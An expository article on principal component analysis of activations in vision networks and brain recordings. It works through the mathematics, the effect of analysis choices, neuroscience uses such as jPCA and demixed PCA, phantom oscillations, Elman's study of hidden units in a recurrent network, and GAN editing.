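# Principal component analysis of activations in vision networks

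## Layer activations and how PCA transforms them

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a statistical method that turns a table of correlated measurements into a new set of uncorrelated ones, ranked by how much each varies. Karl Pearson and Harold Hotelling wrote the earliest papers on it, but it became practical for all but small datasets only decades later, when electronic computers spread (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016, *Principal component analysis*). Researchers who study neural networks apply PCA to activations, the numbers that a network computes between its input and output. A single layer of a vision network, which takes an image as input, can output a hundred thousand activations for one picture. Many of them rise and fall together, and PCA finds the combinations in which they do.

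### From images to an activation matrix

A vision network is a stack of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives from the layer below and usually passes the results through a simple nonlinear function, often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. In a convolutional layer, the weights form small filters. The network applies each filter at every position of a grid over the image, and the grid of results from one filter is a channel. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) gives each neuron three indices, two for its position and one for its channel. All the neurons in a channel share one filter, so researchers often call the channel itself a neuron. This looser usage works for PCA because each channel supplies one axis. Fully connected layers have no positions, so each neuron supplies its own axis. A vision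 transformer cuts the image into patches and computes a list of numbers for each, so patches take the place of grid positions.

A layer with a 14 × 14 grid and 512 channels produces 14 × 14 × 512 = 100,352 numbers for one image. The 512 numbers at any one position form an activation vector, which is a point in activation space. This space has one axis per channel, and these original axes are called the neuron basis.

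PCA needs many activation vectors. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) ran a million random images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, through the image classifier InceptionV1 and recorded the activations at the layer they wanted to study. For N images, this gives an array of size N × h × w × c, where h and w are the height and width of the grid and c is the number of channels. They kept the activation vector at one random position in each image. These vectors form an activation matrix A with N rows, one per image, and c columns, one per neuron.

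One reason to look for other axes is that the original ones may record overlapping information. *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014) describes a ball on a spring filmed by three cameras at odd angles. Each camera records two coordinates, so every frame yields six numbers, although the ball only moves back and forth along a line. The six axes reflect where the cameras stood. A layer's channels may similarly overlap in what they respond to. The analogy is imperfect because the camera positions are arbitrary, whereas ReLU acts on each neuron separately and so gives the neuron axes a role in the computation that rotated axes lack.

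### Finding the components

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, with mean activations 5 and 2 over some set of images. An image that produces the activation vector (8, 3) deviates from the mean by (3, 1). Subtracting the mean μ from every row of the activation matrix A gives the centred matrix X = A − μ.

The next step is the covariance matrix,

C = XᵀX / (N − 1),

which has c rows and c columns. Its diagonal holds the variance of each neuron. The entry in row i and column j is the covariance of neurons i and j, positive if they tend to exceed their means together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. (Some texts divide by N, which changes neither the directions nor the shares of variance.) Let the two neurons have

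C = [[4, 3], [3, 4]],

so that each has variance 4 and their correlation is 3/4.

The variance of the activations along a unit vector v in activation space is vᵀCv, where C is the covariance matrix of the activations. If two neurons each have variance 4 and their covariance is 3, the variance along a direction at angle θ to the first neuron's axis is 4 + 3 sin 2θ. It ranges from 1 at −45 degrees to 7 at 45 degrees.

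With 512 neurons nobody can try every angle, and calculus does the work. Jolliffe and Cadima maximise vᵀCv under the condition vᵀv = 1 by means of a Lagrange multiplier λ. Setting the derivative of vᵀCv − λ(vᵀv − 1) to zero leaves

Cv = λv.

The best direction is therefore an eigenvector of C, a direction that the matrix stretches without turning. Multiplying both sides of Cv = λv by vᵀ shows that the variance along v equals the eigenvalue λ, so the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is principal component 1 (PC1). PC2 is the direction of greatest variance among those at right angles to PC1, and each later component is chosen the same way, at right angles to all the earlier ones. Because C is symmetric, it has a full set of mutually orthogonal eigenvectors, so a single computation can find all the components. They become the columns of a matrix V in order of falling eigenvalue.

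For the two neurons, the eigenvalues solve (4 − λ)² − 9 = 0, which gives 7 and 1. The eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, since multiplying by C turns (1, 1) into (7, 7) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. PC1 measures how far the two neurons rise together, and PC2 measures the difference between them. Real data often produce a similar pair. Jolliffe and Cadima analysed nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth and found that PC1 weighted all nine with the same sign, so it measured overall size, while PC2 contrasted the lengths of a tooth with its heights and widths, an aspect of shape.

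With V in hand, the transformed activations are

A′ = (A − μ)V.

Each entry of A′ is the dot product of a deviation with a component. For the deviation (3, 1) the new coordinates are (3 + 1)/√2 ≈ 2.83 along PC1 and (3 − 1)/√2 ≈ 1.41 along PC2. To go back, use

A = A′Vᵀ + μ,

which works because VVᵀ is the identity matrix. The first coordinate contributes (2, 2) and the second contributes (1, −1). They add up to (3, 1), and adding the mean restores (8, 3).

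| Direction | Variance along it | Share of total variance | Coordinate of the deviation (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 4 | 50% | 3 |
| Neuron 2 | 4 | 50% | 1 |
| PC1 | 7 | 87.5% | 2.83 |
| PC2 | 1 | 12.5% | 1.41 |

PCA loses no information when all c components are kept. It only rotates or reflects the axes, so the squared length of the deviation is 10 in both coordinate systems. One cannot tell from the algebra what a movement along one of the new axes looks like to a human viewer.

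Statisticians call the entries of V loadings and the entries of A′ scores. Jolliffe and Cadima use "principal component" only for the columns of scores and find it confusing when others use it for the eigenvectors. People who study networks mostly mean the eigenvectors, because they want to interpret the directions.

### The same result by singular value decomposition

Software often skips the covariance matrix. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a product of three,

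X = UDVᵀ,

where U and V have orthonormal columns and D is diagonal, with non-negative entries called singular values in descending order. Substituting this into the covariance formula gives XᵀX = VD²Vᵀ, because UᵀU is the identity. So the V of the decomposition is the same V as before, and each eigenvalue of C is a squared singular value divided by N − 1. If the two-neuron covariance matrix came from 101 images, the singular values would be √700 ≈ 26.5 and √100 = 10. The transformed activations come along at no extra cost, since XV = UD.

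In *Principal Component Analysis*, Greenacre, Groenen and colleagues (2023) call singular value decomposition (SVD) a more efficient way to compute PCA than using the covariance matrix. For activations, which method is more efficient depends on the shape of the activation matrix A. If A has a million rows and 512 columns, a program can add up the 512 × 512 covariance matrix batch by batch, without holding all of A in memory as a plain SVD requires.

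Centring is easy to forget because an SVD also runs on raw activations. Jolliffe and Cadima note that some fields use the name SVD only for the uncentred analysis. Centred and uncentred analyses can give similar directions, but this is not guaranteed. In the two-neuron example, which has a mean of (5, 2), the leading uncentred direction is at about 26 degrees to the first neuron's axis. The mean vector is at 22 degrees and the true PC1 is at 45, so the uncentred direction mostly reflects the mean.

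### Why these axes suit the study of variance

Principal components are orthogonal, like the neuron axes, but their coordinates are also uncorrelated, which is usually not true of the neuron axes. The covariance matrix of the transformed activations, VᵀCV, is diagonal, with the eigenvalues of C as its diagonal entries, so the covariance between any two different coordinates is zero. An image's score on PC1 therefore does not help in linearly predicting its score on PC2. Only the eigenvectors of C give orthogonal axes with uncorrelated coordinates.

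Variances can therefore be added. The sum of the diagonal of C is the total variance of the layer, 4 + 4 = 8 in the example. A rotation leaves this sum unchanged, so the eigenvalues have the same total, 7 + 1. The explained variance ratio of a component is its eigenvalue divided by the total, which gives 87.5% for PC1 and 12.5% for PC2. The ratio for the first k components is the sum of their individual ratios. Jolliffe and Cadima mention 70% as a common, though subjective, cutoff. The number of components needed to reach it varies greatly with the data. The first two components explain over 95% of the variance in their fossil teeth data, but only 34% in their other example, winter air pressure at 1,008 points in the Northern Hemisphere.

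The first k components also give the best k-dimensional linear reconstruction of the data in squared error. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared length of a data point's deviation from the mean equals the squared length of its projection onto a k-dimensional subspace through the mean plus the squared error. The deviation's length doesn't depend on the subspace, so the subspace that retains the most variance also leaves the least error, and no k-dimensional subspace retains more than the one along the top k eigenvectors. For the two neurons, keeping only PC1 gives an average squared error of 1, which is the eigenvalue of the discarded component. Keeping only neuron 1 and setting neuron 2 to its mean gives an average squared error of 4.

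That guarantee holds on average but may fail for a particular image. For example, keeping only PC1 changes the deviation (3, 1) to (2, 2), a squared error of 2, while keeping only neuron 1 changes it to (3, 0), a squared error of 1.

The explained variance ratio understates how well a few correlated neurons predict the rest, because it counts only the variance along each axis. Neuron 1's ratio is 50%, but its activation also helps predict neuron 2's, since the two are correlated. The best linear guess for neuron 2's deviation from its mean is three quarters of neuron 1's deviation, which lowers the average squared error from 4, the error from guessing the mean, to 1.75. With this prediction included, neuron 1 accounts for 78% of the total variance, compared with 87.5% for PC1. The ratio also doesn't establish that the network uses a direction. Shlens calls the link between variance and importance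 a strong and sometimes incorrect assumption.

### Choices that change the answer

PCA has no settings to tune, but two researchers can get different components from the same layer if they run it on different data.

Greenacre and colleagues put the choice of scale first in their workflow. Their example describes 149 countries by five indicators, including life expectancy in years and several scores between 0 and 1. Without scaling, life expectancy would dominate the components simply because its numbers are large. The usual remedy is to standardize the data by dividing each centred column by its standard deviation, which turns the covariance matrix into the correlation matrix. In the two-neuron example, standardizing doesn't change the components' directions or shares of variance, since both neurons have the same variance. Tripling neuron 2's output, however, changes the covariance matrix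 to [[4, 9], [9, 36]], moves PC1 to within 15 degrees of neuron 2's axis, and raises PC1's share of the variance to 96%. Standardizing the tripled data reverses these changes to PC1.

Jolliffe and Cadima consider it sensible to use the covariance matrix, without standardizing the variables, when all variables have the same units, but activations have no units. In a ReLU network, tripling a neuron's incoming weights and bias triples its output, and dividing its outgoing weights by three then leaves the network's function unchanged. Unstandardized PCA gives different results before and after this change. Standardizing, however, gives a nearly inactive neuron the same variance as a highly active one, and it fails for a neuron that never fires, because its standard deviation is zero. Dey and colleagues used the PCA routine in the software library scikit-learn, which centres the columns but does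 not rescale them.

PCA results also depend on whether activations are sampled before or after the nonlinearity. For example, two neurons whose weighted sums are exact opposites might have the values (2, −2), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−2, 2) for four images. Before ReLU, these points lie on a line, and PC1 explains 100% of the variance. After ReLU, they become (2, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 2), which form an L-shape, and PC1 explains 91%. When activations are sampled after ReLU, moving along a component and applying the inverse transformation can also produce activations that the layer cannot. In the original example, moving three standard deviations along PC2 from the mean (5, 2) gives about (7.1, −0.1), but a ReLU neuron never outputs a negative number.

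Dey and colleagues sampled one random position per image, a method they borrowed from *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019). Always using the centre of the grid would have favoured whatever photographers put in the middle of a picture. They left out the outermost positions because of artefacts at the border. Using every position produces 196 times as many rows for a 14 × 14 grid but, apart from the borders, estimates the same covariance matrix. The extra rows also add less information than their number suggests, because neighbouring positions cover much of the same picture.

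*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) describes a procedure that averages each channel over all positions before looking for directions. A layer's total covariance is the covariance between the averages of different images plus the average covariance across positions within an image, and averaging discards the second part. A channel that responds strongly to one small patch in every picture may have almost the same average each time, so it will barely affect PCA of the averages. Another option is to treat every channel at every position as its own axis. The components then describe whole spatial layouts, but the layer described above would have 100,352 axes, and with 10,000 images at most 9,999 components can have nonzero variance.

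Finally, the components depend on the set of images as well as the layer. Carter and colleagues list the same dependence as a limitation of their atlases, which map the activations from a million random ImageNet training images. Suppose the images are half photographs and half drawings, and the two-neuron covariance matrix holds within each group, but the photographs centre on a deviation of (2, −2) and the drawings on (−2, 2). The gap between the groups adds 8 to the variance along (1, −1), raising it to 9, while the variance along (1, 1) stays at 7. PC1 and PC2 therefore swap, although the network has not changed. A single extreme image can have the same effect. Among a thousand activation vectors, one with a deviation of (60, −60) adds about 7.2 to the variance along (1, −1), enough to make that direction PC1.

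### Arbitrary signs and unstable directions

If v is an eigenvector, so is −v, with the same eigenvalue. One program may return (1, 1)/√2 as PC1 and another (−1, −1)/√2, so the deviation (3, 1) scores 2.83 in the first and −2.83 in the second. The reconstruction is the same because the score and the eigenvector both change sign, which leaves their product unchanged. Greenacre and colleagues let users reverse any component for convenience. "The positive end of PC3" is therefore meaningful only within a particular run, and comparisons of components between runs should ignore the sign.

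Principal directions are harder to estimate when their eigenvalues are nearly equal, but a modest sample is enough when the eigenvalues are far apart. In *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD*, a note on the covariance of network activations, Feucht (2026) drew 800 random points from a distribution with covariance matrix [[0.9, −0.8], [−0.8, 3.5]]. The estimated entries were about 0.95, −0.88 and 3.43. The true matrix has eigenvalues of roughly 3.7 and 0.7, and the estimated leading direction is within two degrees of the true one.

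Now suppose two neurons each have variance 4 and their covariance is only 0.1. The eigenvalues are 4.1 and 3.9, and PC1 is (1, 1)/√2. With 800 images and roughly normal activations, the estimated covariance has a standard error of about 0.14, so another sample could easily give −0.1. PC1 would then be (1, −1)/√2, perpendicular to its original direction. If the covariance is exactly zero, every direction in the plane has variance 4, so any of them could be PC1. In such cases, the plane spanned by the tied components is stable across samples, so it is safer to compare whole planes than individual components. In a layer with hundreds of neurons, the later eigenvalues tend to be close together, so an interpretation of PC200 by itself deserves more suspicion than one of PC1.

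### What PCA leaves out

The derivation uses only the means and the covariance matrix, so two clouds of activations that share these have the same components, even if their shapes are very different. Shlens gives the example of a person on a Ferris wheel, whose position depends only on the angle of the wheel. PCA doesn't recover this angle. It returns two perpendicular directions in the plane of the wheel, and if the rider's positions are spread evenly around the circle, the variance is the same along both, so they can be any perpendicular pair in that plane.

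Dey and colleagues tried other methods besides PCA, two of which recur in work on vision networks. One is independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the coordinates are statistically independent, meaning that knowing one coordinate gives no information about the others. This is a stricter condition than zero covariance. ICA finds these directions using properties of the data beyond the covariance matrix, and they need not be orthogonal in activation space.

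Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) approximates a matrix of non-negative activations as the product of two smaller non-negative matrices. One contains a set of parts, and the other gives the amount of each part in each activation vector. Each activation vector is thus approximated as a weighted sum of parts, which cannot cancel one another and need not be orthogonal.

PCA and NMF describe the four points that form an L after ReLU differently. PCA uses the difference and the sum of the two neurons as its components, and it needs both for an exact fit. NMF also fits the points exactly with two parts, but its parts are the two neuron axes, and only one is active for any image.

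## Early uses: brain recordings and the hidden units of small networks

Neuroscientists applied PCA to recordings from living neurons before deep image classifiers existed. Their data usually consist of firing rates, the number of electrical pulses (spikes) each neuron emits per second. For most of the twentieth century, they studied these rates one neuron at a time. A researcher would vary something, such as the direction of a monkey's reach, and plot the neuron's firing rate against it to get a curve describing the neuron's tuning.

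### The limits of single-neuron tuning

Equipment partly explains this habit. *Multiregion neuronal activity* (Machado, Kauvar and Deisseroth, 2022) recounts that until recent decades most recordings covered a handful of neurons in one brain region, but researchers can now record thousands at once. The equipment also limited which theories researchers could test. According to a history from the Simons Foundation (2020), the idea that motor cortex, a region that controls movement, works as a dynamical system goes back at least to 1992, but it was hard to test without recordings from whole populations.

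Single neurons were also hard to explain. Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012), in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, recorded from motor cortex while monkeys planned and then made arm reaches. Most neurons had complex responses that often rose and fell more than once and differed from cell to cell. A neuron's preferences during planning were almost uncorrelated with those during movement. Gallego and colleagues (2018), in *Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors*, report that few motor neurons have a simple tuning to one quantity and most correlate with several, including hand position, force and muscle activity.

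Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, pose a similar problem. One neuron responds to several task variables at once, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (Kobak, Brendel and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with 832 neurons from monkeys that felt two vibrations on a fingertip, three seconds apart, and pressed a button to report which had the higher frequency. The usual approach was to select the neurons with significant tuning to the first vibration or to the decision and average each group's responses. The two averages explained 23% of the variance in the population's firing rates, while the first six principal components explained 69%. The comparison favours PCA because it sets six components against two averages and because PCA maximises explained variance. Still, the two averages alone don't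 show what most of the neurons were doing.

### Turning spikes into a matrix

A neuron's spikes vary from trial to trial, while a layer of a vision network gives the same activations each time it receives the same image. Researchers therefore usually smooth and average spikes before running PCA. Churchland and colleagues averaged hundreds of trials per neuron and blurred the rates with a Gaussian filter 20 or 24 milliseconds wide. Averaging also let them combine neurons recorded on different days, since each neuron had an average response to the same set of reaches. But the averages don't show how neurons vary together within a single trial.

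The recordings from monkey N cover 118 neurons and 27 types of reach. The analysis used 200 milliseconds of each reach in 10-millisecond steps, or about 20 time points, which gives a matrix with 118 rows and about 540 columns. Each column holds the activity of all 118 neurons at one moment of one type of reach. The transpose of this matrix corresponds to the activation matrix A, except that its rows are moments of reaches instead of images.

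Firing rates raise the same scaling problem as activations. Churchland and colleagues compromised between raw and standardized rates with "soft" normalization, which gives strongly responding neurons a range of about 1 and weakly responding neurons a smaller range. For example, dividing each neuron's rates by their range plus 5 spikes per second would turn a range of 95 into 0.95 and a range of 5 into 0.5.

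They also centred the data more than ordinary PCA requires. At every time point, they subtracted each neuron's average over all reach types, which removed activity common to every reach and left only the differences between reaches. They then projected the data onto the first six components.

### Rotations in motor cortex

In a dynamical system, the current state and any outside input determine how the state changes next. For example, the position and velocity of a swinging pendulum trace a circle when plotted against each other in suitable units. Churchland and colleagues looked for such circles in the activity of motor cortex during reaches, although a reach, unlike a swing, doesn't repeat.

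PCA ranks directions by variance and ignores the order of the time points, so a rotation may be spread over several components. The team therefore added a step, which they named jPCA. It fits the equation

ẋ = Mx,

where x is the population's position in the space of the first six components, ẋ is its rate of change, and M must be skew-symmetric, meaning that Mᵀ = −M. In two dimensions such a matrix has the form

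M = [[0, −ω], [ω, 0]].

The state always moves at right angles to its position. At the point (1, 0), for example, it moves in the direction (0, ω). It therefore circles the origin at ω radians per second. In six dimensions, the eigenvectors of M identify the plane with the fastest rotation. The jPCA axes are a rotation of the first six principal components, so they cannot reveal a pattern that those six don't contain.

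The population state rotated in the same direction for every type of reach, even when the hand curved in opposite directions. On average, the best plane captured 28% of the total variance, close to the 29% that PC2 and PC3 captured together. The rotation was therefore a large part of the data, but it happened not to line up with any one component. For two of the monkeys, the fitted speeds were between 8.8 and 13.5 radians per second, enough to turn the state roughly 100 to 155 degrees in the 200-millisecond window.

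To test whether ordinary tuning could produce the same rotations, the team simulated neurons tuned to hand velocity and analyzed them in the same way, but found no consistent rotation. Recordings from the arm muscles showed only weak rotations, although muscle activity also rises and falls several times per reach. The researchers concluded that motor cortex is better understood as a system that generates movement than as a set of neurons that each represent some feature of it. But Suresh, Goodman and colleagues (2020), in *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp*, found no such dynamics when monkeys grasped objects, so the conclusion doesn't extend to all hand movements.

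### Components as neural modes

Motor neuroscientists call directions of this kind neural modes. In *Neural Manifolds for the Control of Movement*, Gallego and colleagues (2017) proposed that these modes, rather than single neurons, are the building blocks of population activity. *Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025), a review of computational models of movement, defines the related terms. Latent variables are the coordinates of the activity along the modes as they change over time. If a few modes capture most of the variance, they span a flat surface, or linear manifold, and the activity stays near it. When the modes are found with PCA, they are principal components and the latent variables are transformed activations.

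Calling a principal component a "mode" suggests that it reflects how neurons are wired together. Connected neurons cannot vary independently, so the directions in which they vary may reflect their wiring. PCA alone can't support this hypothesis, because it returns components for any matrix. Gallego and colleagues (2018) looked for support by comparing tasks. The modes from one wrist task resembled those from others, and activity along some of them was also correlated across tasks. They argue that by-products of a task would not have been so similar or correlated across tasks, but they call this evidence indirect because they did not measure connections. Another explanation is that tasks performed with the same arm may require similar patterns of activity, whatever the wiring.

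Williamson, Cowley and colleagues (2016), in *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models*, simulated networks whose wiring was known, each with 4,000 excitatory neurons. In one network the neurons formed 50 densely connected clusters, and in another the connections were uniform. The study used factor analysis, a relative of PCA that splits the covariance matrix into a part that neurons share and a part private to each neuron. For the covariance matrix [[4, 3], [3, 4]] of the earlier two-neuron example, one such split is a shared part [[3, 3], [3, 3]] plus a private variance of 1 for each neuron. The shared part has one mode, (1, 1)/√2, and makes up 75% of the variance.

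The clustered network had shared modes, whose number grew as the researchers sampled more neurons. The uniform network had none at any sample size. Recordings from the primary visual cortex of anaesthetised monkeys looked more like the clustered network. Wiring can therefore produce shared modes, but the comparison doesn't show that it produced the ones found in monkeys.

Because an electrode array reaches only a tiny fraction of the neurons in a region, Williamson and colleagues also checked whether modes survive a larger sample. They compared the modes from 20 neurons with those from 80 and found that the strongest barely changed direction. The top mode, in which most neurons rose and fell together, accounted for over 60% of the shared variance. However, the number of detectable modes kept increasing with more neurons, so the small samples were enough to identify the main directions but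 not all of them. The monkeys were looking at a blank grey screen throughout, which may also make a few modes seem closer to sufficient than they would be with varied pictures.

### Ten thousand neurons and 2,800 images

In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019), Stringer and colleagues showed 2,800 varied natural images to awake mice and recorded about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex at once. They wanted to know how the variance in the responses is spread over the components. A mouse's neurons also fluctuate for many reasons unrelated to the image, including its movements and its level of arousal, and ordinary PCA counts those fluctuations as variance too. Averaging over many repeats would remove them, but one session is too short to show thousands of images dozens of times.

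The team instead showed every image twice and used cross-validated PCA. They found the components from the responses to the first showing, then projected both sets of responses onto them. For each component, they estimated the variance due to the images by taking the covariance between the two sets of coordinates across images. The response to an image is the same in both showings but the noise differs, so the noise adds nothing to the covariance on average.

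Suppose four images have true coordinates (3, 1, −1, −3) along some direction. Noise of (1, −1, −1, 1) in the first showing changes these to (4, 0, −2, −2), and noise of (1, −3, 3, −1) in the second changes them to (4, −2, 2, −4). The variance in the first showing is 8, of which 1.33 is noise. The covariance between the showings is (16 + 0 − 4 + 8)/3 = 6.67, which equals the variance of the true coordinates. The match is exact because the noise in this example is uncorrelated with the signal and between the showings. In real data the match is approximate, and a direction that contains only noise gives a covariance near zero, sometimes slightly below it. The method assumes that the noise is independent between showings. If a mouse were alert for both showings of one picture, some of the effect of its alertness would be counted as a response to the picture.

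With the noise removed, the variance along the nth component was roughly proportional to 1/n, so the tenth component had about a tenth of the variance of the first. If this held exactly over 2,800 components, the first 10 would explain 34% of the variance and the first 100 would explain 61%. Reaching the customary 70% would take about 218. A plot of the first two or three components would omit most of what the mouse's neurons convey about the images.

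The 1/n law persisted when Stringer and colleagues filtered the images to flatten their spectrum, which suggests that the neurons do not simply inherit it from the power-law spectrum of natural images. They explain the law as a balance between capacity and robustness. A population can encode more if its responses spread over many uncorrelated dimensions, but it is more robust if they occupy fewer. They proved that if the variance falls too slowly with n, the code cannot be smooth, so tiny changes in an image may cause large changes in the response. For images that vary in d ways, the variance must fall faster than 1/n^(1 + 2/d), which is close to 1/n when d is large. On this account, the visual cortex uses almost as many dimensions as it can without losing smoothness.

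The exact shape of the spectrum is still disputed. Later components have little variance and are hard to estimate, especially in recordings with more neurons than trials. In *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex*, Pospisil and Pillow developed new estimators for such recordings. They concluded that a broken power law, in which variance falls off faster across the later components than the earlier ones, fits better than a single 1/n law. The leading components would then hold more of the variance than the 1/n law implies.

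A power law also does not give a single number of dimensions. One common measure, the participation ratio, is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. For an exact 1/n spectrum with 2,800 components, it is about 44, whereas explaining 70% of the variance takes 218 components. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* (2026) reports that responses to sets of 2,800 images lie on a linear manifold of about 150 dimensions, and finds no truly low-dimensional structure even for much simpler stimuli such as gratings. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2025) describes a power law that extends over nearly four orders of magnitude of dimensions, and criticises studying only the most prominent ones. The case for describing neural activity with a few modes is therefore stronger when a monkey repeats a few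 dozen reaches than when an animal looks at thousands of pictures.

### Separating the variables in a component

Even a leading component can be hard to interpret. PCA uses no information about the task, so a single component may depend on the stimulus, the decision and the time within the trial, as Kobak and colleagues found in recordings from the prefrontal cortex.

The problem arises even with two neurons. Let s be 1 or −1 depending on the stimulus, and let t be 1 or −1 for late and early in the trial. Neuron 1's deviation from its mean is s + 2t and neuron 2's is 2t. If all four combinations of s and t occur equally often, PC1 is about (0.75, 0.66). The coordinate along PC1 is then about 0.75s + 2.82t, and the coordinate along PC2 is about 0.66s − 0.18t. The stimulus moves the activity along (1, 0) and time moves it along (1, 1). Principal components are always at right angles, but these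 two directions are not, so both components mix the stimulus with time.

Subtracting neuron 2's activity from neuron 1's leaves only s. The stimulus's contribution to the activity, however, lies along (1, 0), not along (1, −1), the direction used to read s. Demixed PCA, the method of Kobak and colleagues, allows for this by using one direction (the decoder) to read a variable and another (the encoder) to reconstruct its effect.

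Ordinary PCA, in their notation, has neurons in the rows of X and minimises

‖X − DᵀDX‖²,

where D reads the coordinates and its transpose rebuilds the data. Demixed PCA first splits the data into averages. In the two-neuron example, averaging over time gives a matrix X_s that contains only the effect of the stimulus. The method then minimises

‖X_s − FDX‖²,

in which the encoder F need not be the transpose of D. With the decoder (1, −1) and the encoder (1, 0), this error is zero. For the vibration task, Kobak and colleagues split the data into parts that depend on time alone, on the stimulus, on the decision, and on the interaction of stimulus and decision, plus noise. Each part gets its own decoders and encoders, and a formula based on singular value decomposition finds them without any trial-and-error search.

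The extra freedom has drawbacks. Directions for different variables need not be orthogonal, so their shares of variance no longer simply add up. Like other decoding methods, demixed PCA can fit noise, so Kobak and colleagues add a penalty tuned by cross-validation. The method also needs labels, so it can't isolate a variable the experimenter hasn't recorded, whereas PCA may still show that something is varying.

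### Phantom oscillations

When researchers plot a recording's coordinates along its components against time, the curves often look like waves. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, Shinn (2023) warned that such waves can appear even when nothing in the data oscillates, if the signals are smooth or are shifted copies of one another. Dyer and Kording (2023), in a commentary on Shinn's paper titled *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, point out that dimensionality reduction optimises particular statistical features of the data, which may not match the most intuitive explanation.

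Smoothness produces waves through the covariance between time points. If a signal is smooth, its values at neighbouring times are similar, and if its statistics don't change over time, the covariance of two time points depends only on the gap between them. Take four time points arranged in a ring, each with variance 2, a covariance of 1 with its two neighbours and 0 with the point opposite:

[[2, 1, 0, 1], [1, 2, 1, 0], [0, 1, 2, 1], [1, 0, 1, 2]].

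Apart from the constant pattern (1, 1, 1, 1), the leading eigenvectors are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), both with eigenvalue 2. They are a cosine and a sine sampled at four points, and they trace a circle when plotted against each other. These waves appear even though nothing in the construction oscillates, because any covariance matrix that depends only on the distance between points around a ring has waves as its eigenvectors. Smoothness gives the slow waves the largest eigenvalues. A real recording has a beginning and an end, so its eigenvectors are only approximately waves, and the slowest may cover just half a cycle.

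Shifts have a similar effect, as Kobak and colleagues describe in an appendix. Suppose every neuron produces the same single bump of activity, f(t), but with a small delay τ that differs between neurons. Then

f(t − τ) ≈ f(t) − τf′(t) + ½τ²f″(t).

PCA represents the bump with one component and its slope f′ with another, which goes up and then down like one cycle of a wave. The third term changes direction one more time. With larger delays, more of these terms matter, and the components start to resemble a Fourier series, a sum of waves of increasing frequency.

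Churchland and colleagues found rotations in motor cortex recordings but none in their simulated velocity-tuned neurons. Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016), in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, ran a similar simulation in which the delay between neural activity and movement varied, and rotations appeared. *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation* (2019) attributes the rotations in Churchland's data to neurons that reach their peak rates one after another, in the same order across reaches. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* (2024) proposes that a wave of activity spreading across the cortex could produce such an order.

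Researchers can test whether a wave is spurious by making artificial data that keep the statistical features suspected of causing it but destroy the structure of interest. Michaels and colleagues independently reassigned each neuron's responses among the types of reach, while preserving the overall relationships between neurons. The rotations in motor cortex depended uniquely on the original assignment, unlike those of the simulated tuned neurons. This supports the dynamical account over the tuning model they simulated, but it doesn't rule out every explanation based on timing.

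A simpler check is to analyse a window twice as long. The period of a phantom wave depends on the window's length, so the wave should stretch, whereas a real 2-hertz oscillation stays at 2 hertz. Looking at individual neurons also helps, because a real oscillation shared by the population should appear in at least some of their unprocessed firing rates.

Phantom waves can appear even in an image classifier, which has no time axis. If a researcher treats every grid position as its own axis, the overlap between neighbouring positions may turn the components into smooth stripes across the grid, whatever the images show. Neurons tuned to evenly spaced edge angles are also shifted copies of one another, so their responses to a rotating edge yield pairs of sine and cosine components. These components contain the angle, but a researcher needs both members of a pair to read it.

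### Hidden units around 1990

Two decades before the work on reaching, the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman used PCA on artificial neurons. He was one of the connectionists, who modelled thought with small trained networks, and he wanted to know how such a network could handle grammar without explicit rules. In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (Elman, 1991), he trained a network to predict the next word in sentences from a small artificial language. The network had a layer of 70 hidden units between its input and output. With each new word, this layer also received a copy of its own previous activations, so its state could reflect earlier words.

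Some of the sentences had a clause in the middle, such as "boy who boys chase chases boy". To predict "chases" rather than "chase", the network must retain the information that the first noun was singular while it processes a plural one. Elman expected this information to be distributed, with no single unit representing "singular" and each unit helping to represent many distinctions. The activations of one unit would then be nearly useless as evidence of what the network had retained. Neuroscientists later met the same difficulty with single neurons in motor and prefrontal cortex.

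In earlier work he had averaged the activation vectors for each word and grouped them by distance. Nouns separated from verbs, and animate nouns from inanimate ones. This kind of grouping shows which states are similar, but not the directions along which they differ or how the state moves during a sentence. PCA could show both. He ran sentences through the trained network with its weights fixed, saved the hidden activations and applied PCA to them.

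The states for "boy who boys chase chases boy" and for the same sentence with a plural subject separated along PC2 after the first noun and stayed apart until the main verb, when the network no longer needed the distinction. For sentences with several embedded clauses, he plotted PC1 against PC11. Each clause traced a similar path, shifted slightly from the previous one, which suggested that the network represented the level of embedding by this shift. A plot of only the two or three components with the most variance would have left out PC11.

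Elman's plots became a model for reading a network's state as a path through activation space. They are weaker as evidence about what any one component means. With 70 components to choose from and only a few sentences in each plot, some component will separate the sentences by chance. The plots also don't show whether the output units use PC2 to predict the verb. Testing that would require changing the activations along PC2 and seeing whether the prediction switches from "chases" to "chase".

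## Principal components as controls in image-generating GANs, 2020 onward

Elman only read his network's activations, but in a network that generates images, researchers can also move the activations along a component and see how the image changes. Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) used this in *GANSpace* to turn principal components into sliders for editing images, for example by rotating a head or changing hair colour.

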